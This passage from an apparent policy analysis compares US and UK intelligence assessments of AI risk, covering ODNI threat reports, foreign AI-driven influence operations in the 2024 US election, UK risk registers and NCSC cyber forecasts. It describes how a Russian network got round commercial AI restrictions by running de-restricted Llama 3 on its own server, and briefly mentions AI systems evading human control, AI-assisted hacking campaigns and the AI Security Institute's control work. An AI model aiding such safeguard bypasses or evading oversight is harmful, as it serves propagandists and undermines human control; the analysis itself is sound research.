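Her remarks on China also varied between versions. The written statement includes Beijing's aim to lead in AI by 2030, followed by the clause "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", and then says that the widespread adoption of AI brings risks. The sentence would make more sense with "does not". She left the clause out at both hearings, and in the Senate she also left out the 2030 aim. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) shows that she restored the aim for the House committee a day later.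 At both hearings she said "serious risks" instead of "risks". These small changes may mean nothing, but they are a reason to check which version a news story quotes.

### The editions side by side

The table applies the four questions to the assessments and excludes testimony unless noted. The 2019 row includes the judgments that adversaries would probably use deepfakes in influence campaigns and that interactions between advanced AI systems could have unexpected results. Both come from the same assessment as Coats's forecast of specialised systems.

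| Edition | Capability growth | Misuse | Autonomy | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | In general terms: faster progress in specialised systems | Adversaries' deepfakes | Briefly: unexpected results when AI systems interact | "Likely" and "probably", but no date |
| 2020 | No public edition | No public edition | No public edition | No public edition |
| 2021 | No: AI is a field to watch | In general terms: technology empowers small groups | No | None; 2030 is China's own target |
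| 2022 | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| 2023 | In general terms: unspecified breakthroughs | Surveillance and repression by governments | No | "Likely" over several years, for automated surveillance |
| 2024 | In part: AI-generated viruses and new chemical weapons | Repression abroad, Chinese surveillance, Russian deepfakes | No | "Likely" over several years, for repression |
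| 2025 | No | Chinese military deception, Russian deepfakes | No | Probability terms for China's plans; 2030 is China's own target |
| 2026 | In general terms: "broad new capabilities" in the coming years | Military uses, with no user named; Gabbard added the extortion case | Briefly: a call for human control | None in the AI passage; Gabbard added "likely" for cyber threats |

The clearest change since 2023 is in how ODNI describes military uses of AI. That year it wrote about large-scale data analysis that could influence "the future battlefield". It reported in 2024 that the Chinese military was researching AI for its missiles, in 2025 that Russia had AI-enabled equipment in the field, and in 2026 that AI had "already been employed" to help choose targets. ODNI was probably following events, above all the war in Ukraine. It described each step once armies had taken it or were visibly working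 on it.

The economic race took longer to become central to the assessments. ODNI had worried about Chinese technology since at least 2021, but in 2023 it introduced AI as a governance problem, saying that companies and governments could not keep up. In 2024 ODNI wrote of "winners and followers" in the same section. By 2026 it had replaced the governance problem at the start of the chapter with the observation that leadership in emerging technologies increasingly defines "global power and influence".

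ODNI did not forecast in any of these years what frontier AI would be able to do by a given date. It came closest in 2024, when it listed the viruses and chemical weapons as possible consequences, but it did not say how likely they were or how soon they might come. In the 2026 statement, Gabbard said AI capabilities were "rapidly advancing" but did not say where that might lead. Slow publication can't explain the lack of a forecast in 2026, because ODNI used information up to 14 March and published four days later.

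The quantum passage in the same chapter shows that ODNI can write publicly about a future capability without needing a date or a secret source. ODNI describes a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption and says that no country has built one. It explains that such a computer could let outsiders read or alter protected financial, health and government data. It calls the timeframe unclear and lists obstacles, including the difficulty of scaling up the hardware. ODNI gives no comparable account of what might come next in AI, although AI already exists and ODNI says armies are using it.

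## How US intelligence judged generative AI in the 2024 election

On 23 September 2024, ODNI published a short update on foreign threats to that November's presidential election. It contains what is probably US intelligence agencies' most detailed public judgment on generative AI outside the Annual Threat Assessment. ODNI named the states using AI, described what they made with it, and listed what they would have to achieve for the danger to grow. Officials and researchers have since published enough evidence to check much of this judgment.

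### Six updates before the vote

Avril Haines, then the Director, announced the series on 9 July 2024. In ODNI's *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (2024), she promised the public regular reports on election threats, including foreign malign influence (covert or deceptive efforts by foreign states to shape another country's politics or public opinion). ODNI issued an update that day and five more before the vote, the last about two weeks before election day.

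ODNI distinguished influence from interference, which means attempts to disrupt the voting or the count. Its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) said ODNI had not seen any foreign actor try to interfere in the conduct of the election. The judgment on AI is therefore about what voters see and hear, and does not cover attacks on voting machines.

The amount ODNI said about AI varied widely. At the first briefing in July, an official called AI "a malign influence accelerant", The Washington Times (2024) reported. American examples came later. The official pointed instead to Taiwan, where China was probably behind dozens of videos of AI-generated newscasters reading from a book of supposed scandals about a former president. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* did not mention AI. In early September, ODNI mentioned AI in only half a sentence, about Iran's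 fake news articles.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) provided the detail on 23 September. An official told reporters, "This is now happening here."

| State | What it made with AI | What the material was for |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Text, images, audio and video, more than any other state | Helping Donald Trump, discrediting Kamala Harris and the Democrats, and inflaming disputes such as immigration |
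| Iran | Social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish | Dividing voters over the candidates and issues such as the war in Gaza |
| China | News anchors, and profile pictures for fake accounts | Improving China's image and deepening American disputes over drugs, immigration and abortion |

ODNI said China was not using AI in any operation meant to influence the outcome of a US election. It also cautioned that Russia had not released all of its AI content and had spread some of it more widely than the rest, so voters saw only part of it.

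The *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024*, which dealt mostly with races for Congress, did not mention AI. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) mentioned it again. In that update, the agencies expected more foreign social media posts and said some were "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". This was a very safe forecast, because ODNI had already reported that Iran was writing posts with AI.

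### An accelerant, under three conditions

In the September update, ODNI judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations", but that it had not yet seen AI "revolutionize" them. An official said at the briefing that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler" (Michigan Public, 2024).

The distinction makes sense given the work that propaganda involves. Someone has to choose a story, write or film it, translate it, publish it somewhere that looks respectable and get people to share it. Generative AI makes the writing and translation much easier, but it does not give an unknown website an audience.

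ODNI said the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

- get past the restrictions built into many AI tools, and remain undetected;
- develop sophisticated models of their own;
- target and spread the content strategically.

CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses* quotes a senior official as saying that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas".

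It is not clear whether an operation needs all three. ODNI's written update joined them with "and", but CyberScoop and The Washington Times both quote the official as saying "or". Neither word is quite right. A state that has its own model does not need to get past the restrictions in someone else's, so it needs only one of the two to get a tool that will write propaganda on request. Either way, it still has to avoid detection and reach the right people.

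ODNI gave no probability that anyone would meet the conditions, and no confidence level. "Thus far" limits the judgment to what the agencies had seen by September 2024. ODNI also did not define a revolution in influence operations, so there is no agreed point at which more acceleration would become one. The judgment is still more useful than most of what ODNI has written about AI, because readers can learn from its conditions what to watch for.

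Officials explained the judgment to reporters by saying that the content was "not as believable as you might expect" and that detection tools could often identify it. They declined to discuss the scope or impact of the operations, partly because this would have required them to monitor social media activity that the First Amendment protects. ODNI was therefore describing how foreign states worked, and it did not measure how voters responded or claim that AI had changed no votes.

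### One Russian network, with and without AI

A Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 shows how the conditions work in practice. In 2024 it spread a false story that Harris had paralysed a 13-year-old girl in a hit-and-run accident in San Francisco in 2011. According to Reuters' *Fake Kamala hit-and-run story is the work of Russian propaganda group* (2024), Microsoft found that the network had paid an actor to play the victim on video and published the claim on the website of a fake San Francisco news outlet, "KBSF-TV". Microsoft also found that the site was only days old. Posts that cited the story drew millions of views, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*.

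ODNI said Russian influence actors had staged the video, one of the most prominent fakes of the campaign. It relied on an actor and a new website, and officials told reporters that it did not involve AI.

But the network did use AI for other work, and researchers have documented this unusually well because its operators kept making mistakes.

The operators of DC Weekly, a fake American news site with close ties to the network, had little trouble with the restrictions on commercial AI tools. The site at first copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that in September 2023 it began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. The operators told the model what slant to take, such as cynicism about NATO and the US government, and it followed these instructions. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and sometimes published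 articles that still had the model's notes about its instructions at the end.

The network's operators later stopped depending on American companies. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported evidence that the network, which the threat-intelligence company calls CopyCop, was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. Meta had released Llama 3 for anyone to download, and other people had removed its restrictions. The network used a small, free model, whereas ODNI had written about states that "develop their own sophisticated models".

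Recorded Future notes that removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions. In 2025 the network's sites were still publishing the model's requests for clearer instructions in the middle of news articles. But with the free model, no company could now cut off the operators' access or read their prompts.

AI helped least with distribution. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans that Recorded Future found in 2025, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing news from elsewhere. When a story did spread, it was usually because pro-Russian influencers had promoted it. Before the election, Recorded Future (2024) had judged that the AI-generated articles were unlikely to matter as much as the targeted stories. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* reported that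 people had produced the targeted content that was gaining traction.

In this network, AI mostly wrote the routine articles that made a fake site look like a working newsroom, while people invented the stories meant to do damage. This closely fits ODNI's judgment, though the idea that a state would need its own sophisticated model has held up less well than the rest.

### Three statements on fabricated videos

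In the last two weeks of the campaign, ODNI issued three joint statements with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems.

On 24 October 2024, a video spread that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Trump and leaving those for Harris alone. WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* includes a researcher's post from that day. The agencies attributed the video to Russia in a joint statement the next day, which is very fast for a public attribution.

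In the 1 November statement, they attributed to Russia a video of people who claimed to be Haitian and to have voted illegally in Georgia, and another that accused someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe. In the 4 November statement, the day before the vote, they added a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona and an article that accused officials across the swing states of planning to rig the count. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* traces the Pennsylvania and Georgia videos to Storm-1516 and reports that they drew hundreds of thousands of views on X.

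The agencies said Russia had "manufactured" these videos of events that had not happened, but did not mention AI in any of the statements. "Manufactured" could describe a scene filmed with actors or one generated by a computer, so the statements alone are not enough to count the videos as AI deepfakes.

The statements followed an approach the agencies' own analysts had recommended. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), which Haines declassified on 16 October, judged that combining warnings to adversaries, public messages rebutting false stories, and contact between local officials and law enforcement had "the best chance of thwarting foreign influence efforts after the election".

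### What the evidence after the vote showed

On 31 December 2024, the Treasury Department gave the most specific official account of AI use when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The department said in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that the centre had used generative AI to produce disinformation quickly and publish it across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. The GRU helped pay for the websites, the server that ran the AI tools, and the rent on the apartment that housed the server. Recorded Future thinks the centre and the GRU very likely support the network behind the hit-and-run video.

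According to the Treasury, the centre built its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. The server was a practical way round one of ODNI's conditions, and the centre was using it during the campaign in which officials called foreign actors "behind". But the Treasury did not say how many people read the 100 sites. It also accused the centre of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate, but did not say that the video involved AI.

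Technology companies reported little sign of success. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations since the start of the year, and that AI had not given them a meaningful breakthrough in building viral audiences. In December, Meta said that AI-made political content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Both companies had a commercial interest in reassuring the public. OpenAI could also see only the operations that used its own products, so its figures would not cover AI run on a server like the one a Moscow operation kept in a rented apartment.

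Wack and colleagues came closest to measuring what AI changed. They compared the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly posted between April and November 2023, before and after the site adopted AI on 20 September. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain. The site also covered a wider range of topics, since its operators could now have the model add a slant to neutral reports from mainstream outlets or to Russian reports that needed translation.

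The researchers then tested whether the AI-assisted articles worked as propaganda. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom remained in the final analysis. People who read an article from either period were considerably more likely to agree with its main claim than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

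So AI let the site publish more than twice as much with no measurable loss of quality. This is what one would expect from an accelerant, but that word can sound too comforting. If there are twice as many articles and each persuades as well as before, the total effect could double, provided that people read the additional articles. Wack and colleagues paid people to read the articles, so the study doesn't measure how many Americans would have read them by choice. The data also come from a single site in 2023, and the researchers could not rule out that its operators changed something else when they adopted AI.

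For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes that circulated on social media between May and December 2024, made up of 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. The collection suggests that still images deserve more attention than they received in the official statements, which were almost entirely about video. Because it was hand-picked, it cannot show how many deepfakes there were in total.

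This evidence supports ODNI's account of how foreign states used AI in 2024, but it doesn't establish whether foreign AI content changed any votes, or how many. Counts of articles, websites and views measure supply or exposure. To estimate an effect on the result, researchers would have to compare the votes of similar people who did and did not see the content. Recorded Future calls the network's impact "significant", but it means engagement on social media, and it sells protection against such threats.

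### The end of the public warnings

ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center did much of the election work. It combined the agencies' intelligence on foreign influence and privately warned campaigns and organisations when a foreign state targeted them. SC Media's *Private warnings of foreign election interference on the rise* reported that these warnings increased before the 2024 vote.

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation that cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 per cent and moved the centre's main functions to other parts of the office. CISA, the FBI and the State Department had already reduced the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

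The administration said it was reducing the centre because other bodies already did the same work and because the Biden administration had used the centre to justify suppressing free speech. Critics replied that the centre existed to coordinate work scattered across the government, so closing it would make duplication worse. Senator Mark Warner agreed that ODNI needed reform but did not trust Gabbard to carry it out.

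The free speech argument has some basis. In the late-July update, ODNI said that foreign states relied on "witting and unwitting Americans" to spread their stories, and an agency that tracks such stories will eventually encounter Americans who sincerely believe them. The updates were also politically awkward because ODNI said publicly that Russia preferred Trump and Iran preferred Harris. But officials in 2024 recognised the free speech problem and declined to measure impact because of it. The joint statements named foreign governments and particular fake videos, and contained no requests to remove posts. Identifying a video as Russian and false does not seem to censor any American.

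The claim of duplication is harder to judge from outside. The public would have lost little if other offices had kept publishing the same warnings, but ODNI stopped its election briefings to Congress that year, and its 2026 Annual Threat Assessment covers neither foreign threats to elections nor the use of AI to deceive voters.

The briefings have resumed under Jay Clayton, which restores oversight, but voters do not hear what officials tell a committee in private. By early October 2026, a month before the midterms, there was little sign of a series of public updates like the one in 2024, when ODNI had published five by the same point in the campaign.

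### Does the judgment still hold?

Foreign operators have not become less active. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new websites from the Storm-1516 network in the first nine months of 2025, including sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, documented 77 of the network's operations up to March 2025 and reports that it used both deepfakes and videos with amateur actors. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the network's output of deepfakes more than doubled between the first quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, with elections in Hungary, Armenia and Moldova among the targets. Resemble AI's account is second-hand and the company has a commercial interest in concern about deepfakes, but the increase it reports is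 consistent with the other evidence.

More output would still count as acceleration, so the stronger reason to revisit the judgment is that several of the facts behind it have changed. Anyone can now download a capable model without restrictions, so restrictions on AI tools are largely no longer an obstacle. Officials also relied on the poor quality of AI content in 2024, and video and audio models have had two years of development since then. An investigator at the disinformation-detection company Alethea told Axios in 2025 that generative AI had also made influence work cheap enough for many more firms to offer it. States that hire contractors, as Russia and China were doing in 2024, therefore have more to choose from.

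The best argument that the judgment still holds is that reaching people remains difficult. People also challenge fakes posted in public. Clint Watts, who led Microsoft's threat analysis, said in September 2024 that crowds on social media had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes". He added that people were more easily fooled when alone.

Chatbots could make that exception more important. Everything ODNI described in 2024 was material for people to read or watch, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections one by one. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 election and published in Nature in December 2025, a chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. These shifts were modest, and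 the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A foreign state would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, which is a version of ODNI's condition about targeting and spreading content. If it succeeded, the conversations would be private, so nobody else would be there to point out the deception.

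## What UK central assessments say about AI

The British public can read about AI in a risk register, a national security strategy, occasional remarks by officials and a 2023 government paper that drew on intelligence, but the UK publishes no yearly intelligence report with a chapter on AI. The 2023 paper's forecasts about AI are more precise than those in any US Annual Threat Assessment, but they ran only to 2025, and the later central documents are much vaguer.

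### What the Joint Intelligence Committee publishes

AI falls within the remit of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The government's older web page on the JIC lists scientific and technical matters among its subjects, alongside defence, terrorism and international crime, and describes the chair's specific duty to ensure that the committee provides warning. No law requires the JIC to publish a yearly assessment, whereas Section 617 requires the Director of National Intelligence to do so.

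Many of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) papers that the public can read are old. One example is *JIC Assessment, 15 March 2002*, now available as an archive document. The government occasionally releases a current judgment to support a decision. In August 2013, on the day MPs voted on military action, it published a letter in which the JIC's chairman told the prime minister it was highly likely that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which oversees the agencies, also sometimes quotes the JIC's chair. Iran International covered one such remark, from the ISC's report on Iran, about Tehran's "deep suspicion" of Britain.

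If the JIC has released its own paper on AI, it has attracted little notice, though its analysts may have studied the subject in private. Assessments of slow-moving dangers do not have to stay secret, since the government has published one on how ecosystem collapse could threaten national security.

### The 2023 paper on generative AI

The closest substitute for a JIC paper on AI is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The government released it on 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper has no named author. It drew on "existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source", but the government did not identify who produced the intelligence assessments or which of the paper's judgments relied on them. It is therefore safer to describe the paper as informed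 by intelligence than as the intelligence agencies' agreed view.

The paper leaves out military uses of AI. It covers only the period up to 2025, because AI was progressing quickly and experts did not agree on how to measure and compare models. It uses terms from the Probability Yardstick throughout and prints the Yardstick at the end, so readers can convert most of the main judgments into probability ranges.

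| Subject | What the government expected up to 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers | They would carry out attacks that had been beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) |
| Fraud and other crime | AI would make scams, impersonation and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) |
| Cyber attacks | AI would fully automate hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) |
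| Terrorism | The need for physical supplies would still hinder sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) |
| Weapons | AI could gather knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks | None given |
| Freely available models | They would overtake the leading commercial models | Highly unlikely (10–20%) |
| Unpredictable AI systems | They would be one source of risks that nobody had anticipated | Almost certain (95–100%) |

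The government judged full automation of hacking within about 18 months "unlikely", by which it meant roughly a three in ten chance. That is a bolder judgment than it sounds, and a reader who took "unlikely" in its everyday sense would probably have found it reassuring.

On weapons, the government described an ability AI already has, but said attackers would still need to get components and equipment and learn practical skills that written instructions don't teach. It added that these barriers were already falling and that generative AI could speed this up. In 2024, ODNI referred to "new chemical weapons" without a comparable explanation.

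The paper has much less on autonomy. The government mentioned "mishap" as well as malicious use, and warned that a large organisation's inappropriate use of AI could cause one failure after another. It did not discuss a system that resists or escapes its operators' control.

The same release covered loss of control in a separate discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, and included scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the Government Office for Science, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. *Frontier AI* acknowledges a review panel of outside experts and carries a notice that it "does not represent a policy position". In October 2023, then, the government was already separating intelligence assessment from technical research, with AI misuse in the paper that used probability terms and loss of control in one that it described as a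 basis for discussion.

### How the forecasts turned out

The government described the period as both "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months". Eighteen months from October 2023 ended in April 2025, but a reader could reasonably take "to 2025" to include the whole year. The end date matters because some of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking came to light in the second half of 2025.

Hacking was not fully automated by either date, so the government's forecast was correct. The closest public case is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. One outcome can't show whether three in ten was a good estimate, but the campaign came close enough to full automation that a much lower figure would seem too low.

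The forecast about less skilled attackers also looks sound, and the extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 is consistent with it. However, it is hard to test whether an attack was "previously unattainable" for a given criminal without knowing what they could have done alone.

There are striking examples of AI-assisted fraud but few good measurements of it. Professional Security described a case in which criminals stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate officials on a video call, which shows that the method works. The government had forecast that fraud would become more frequent, but checking this would require figures that separate AI-assisted fraud from other fraud.

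The same account mentions people who used AI to help plan violent acts. By the end of 2025, there was no public case of a terrorist group using generative AI to carry out a sophisticated physical attack it could not otherwise have managed. This fits the government's point about supplies.

The evidence on weapons became more worrying, though still indirect. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons among the areas of growing concern in an international scientific review published in 2026. The government had given no probability for this risk, so there is no forecast to check.

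The forecast held because the leading commercial models remained ahead overall, but freely available models came closer to the frontier than "highly unlikely" might suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

The government was probably too pessimistic in expecting AI's risks to political systems and societies to become as significant as its digital risks during the period. Foreign states did use AI widely in the 2024 US election, but researchers found that it led to more propaganda, with little sign that it persuaded more people. This judgment is provisional because an effect on public trust could be slower and harder to detect.

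The forecast of unanticipated risks was almost certain to prove correct because the field was new. It was a useful warning to officials about the paper's limits, but it gave them nothing specific to prepare for.

The UK government updated the web version of *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* on 28 April 2025, about 18 months after publication, but did not change the judgments or their time limit.

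### AI in the National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers both threats, which come from people who mean to do harm, and hazards, such as floods and accidents. In principle, this scope suits AI better than that of an assessment built around hostile states, because it could include a dangerous AI system whose owner is not hostile.

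AI first appeared in the UK government's National Risk Register in the 2023 edition, Tech Monitor reported. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses cyber attacks as its example in the passage on AI. It says AI can automate these attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and "lower the barrier for entry". Darren Jones, the minister who presented the changes to Parliament, similarly said that AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks", according to Defence Online (2026).

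The register rates each event's likelihood and impact on five-point scales. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events over two years and other events over five, because malicious threats change faster. They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible. A government department is responsible for each risk, and expert panels review the risks, so the scores don't come only from intelligence analysts.

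The 2026 edition includes new scenarios for cyber attacks on data centres, a water company and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that each has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, which can include up to 200 deaths. The magazine calls this likelihood "highly unlikely", whereas the UK government's guide labels the same range "High" when discussing pandemics. The chance is low in everyday terms but high compared with most other disasters in the register. The scores apply to the attacks as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much AI has added to the danger.

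The UK government classes AI itself as a "chronic risk", a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The four-page entry on AI deals mainly with frontier models. It covers disinformation, fraud, biased decisions, lost jobs and cyber attacks, and says that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". It also raises the possibility of an AI arms race that would make international agreement on misuse harder.

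The entry was already out of date when it was published. Its claim that computing power for training AI "is currently doubling every 3-4 months" is based on a 2023 review, and its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and making images from prompts. By July 2025, commercial systems could also write and test software with little supervision. The government listed unskilled attackers' growing access to AI as a short-term trend, but it did not forecast what later models might be able to do, give probabilities or mention loss of control in the entry.

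In February 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to this in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He pointed to the entry on chronic risks and disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) holds a separate AI risk register that does include these scenarios. The new risks that the government announced in July did not include loss of control.

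This choice may reflect the register's format, which describes events with a beginning and an end, such as a flood or an explosion. Officials may struggle to describe a loss of control that way, although they have done so for other failures without an attacker. The 2026 edition adds "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty software update. A widely used AI system that malfunctioned could cause similar disruption. A low probability would not explain the choice, because the register's bottom band covers events with a chance below 0.2 per cent. The government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so the classified version may differ.

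### The strategy, Parliament and the agency heads

The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* is a statement of policy, so it is better evidence of what ministers want to do about AI than of what analysts expect. According to techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments*, the strategy aims to build up national capacity in AI and other frontier technologies, speed up their adoption in key sectors, and improve understanding of the security risks. The first two aims are mainly about developing and using the technology. In the third, the government acknowledges the risks but leaves the analysis to others.

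A year later, the UK government (2026) named AI among the country's longer-term challenges in a progress report on its resilience plan. The report described "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust, and singled out deepfakes that spread false news. It took a wider view of harm than ODNI did in 2026 but was less specific about who might cause it.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) scrutinises the agencies and does not produce its own competing forecast. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* was published in December 2025. UK Defence Journal's *Russia, Iran and China pose multi-faceted UK threat, MPs warn* highlights the report's warnings about espionage, sabotage, cyber operations and attacks on dissidents. The report covers April 2023 to March 2025, a period that ended before the AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Anthropic disclosed later in 2025.

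Agency heads can speak about newer developments, though without the rigour of a formal assessment. In December 2025 Blaise Metreweli, in her first public speech as chief of the foreign intelligence service MI6, included AI among the technologies changing the nature of conflict. She also said that control over such technologies was moving from states to companies and sometimes to individuals. This shift is relevant to misuse because it gives intelligence services a wider range of people to watch, but she gave no probability or date for it.

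Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, should be thinking about AI systems that might evade human control, along with MI5 and the AI Security Institute. The House of Lords Library reproduced his remarks in a briefing for peers.

### Intelligence analysts and the AI Security Institute

The UK documents give different answers to the four questions depending on which part of government wrote them.

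| Source | Capability growth | Misuse | Autonomy | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper on generative AI | Yes, up to 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, activists and lone attackers | Only mishaps and unpredictable systems | Both |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | In general terms | Fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and possible bioweapons | No | Neither |
| Guide to the 2026 risk register | No | Faster and easier cyber attacks | No | For whole events, not for AI's contribution |
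| DSIT ministers' answers, 2026 | In general terms: "very rapid progress" is possible | Not specified | Yes: loss of control | Neither |

The last row comes from two replies to Parliament in March 2026 by the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) refers to "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". In the other reply, Narayan accepted that many experts take loss of control seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute.

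The institute is part of DSIT and tests frontier models. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit, a week after forecasting that it was "highly likely" governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress. The House of Lords Library describes two teams that work on loss of control. The control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, such as having a person audit behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged. The alignment team funds research into training systems to do what people intend. Another DSIT unit, the Central AI Risk Function, coordinates work on AI risks with the institute.

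This division follows from the evidence each side can collect. An intelligence agency can recruit sources or intercept messages to learn what a hostile group plans to do with a model, but it would learn little that way about how the model behaves when nobody has told it to do harm. The institute can test that behaviour directly, but it has no comparable way to learn about the people who might misuse the model.

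The split is not complete. The institute also studies misuse, and the government cited a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" when it renamed the institute in 2025. Intelligence agencies work with universities and industry in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024. The Joint Intelligence Organisation consults specialists elsewhere in government, so the institute's findings could reach a JIC paper, but the public can't tell whether they do.

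DSIT's AI risk register is the most obvious place to combine the two kinds of evidence, because Jarvis described it as covering AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say whether officials have estimated how likely the register's loss-of-control scenarios are.

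## How cyber assessments forecast the growth of AI capabilities

Cyber security agencies make AI forecasts for specific periods more readily than other intelligence bodies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the country defend against hacking, has published two, covering the periods to 2025 and 2027. In each, the NCSC named the kinds of attacker that would gain from AI and the parts of an attack where AI would help, and attached a probability term to most of its judgments.

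The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. They belong to the profession PHIA leads and use its Probability Yardstick, but neither forecast includes confidence levels.

### Who would gain by 2025

The NCSC released the first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. Its main judgment was that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected some attackers to gain much more than others.

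| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
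| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

"Uplift" means what AI adds to an attacker's existing ability. The NCSC's scale ranks "uplift" above "moderate uplift", an order that readers can easily misread. The NCSC did not define the levels by time saved or extra successful attacks, so nobody can check exactly whether a group received "moderate uplift".

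The largest gains were in deception because language models could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal a fraud. Criminals often use such messages to gain initial access for a ransomware attack. The NCSC therefore judged it likely that AI would add to the global ransomware threat. It also thought AI would help attackers identify the valuable files in a victim's data, which explains the gains in the last row.

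The NCSC expected malware development and movement through networks to keep depending on human experts. It thought a model could produce malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples, and saw a realistic possibility (40 to just under 50 per cent) that the most capable states had enough malware to train such a model. It judged that more sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

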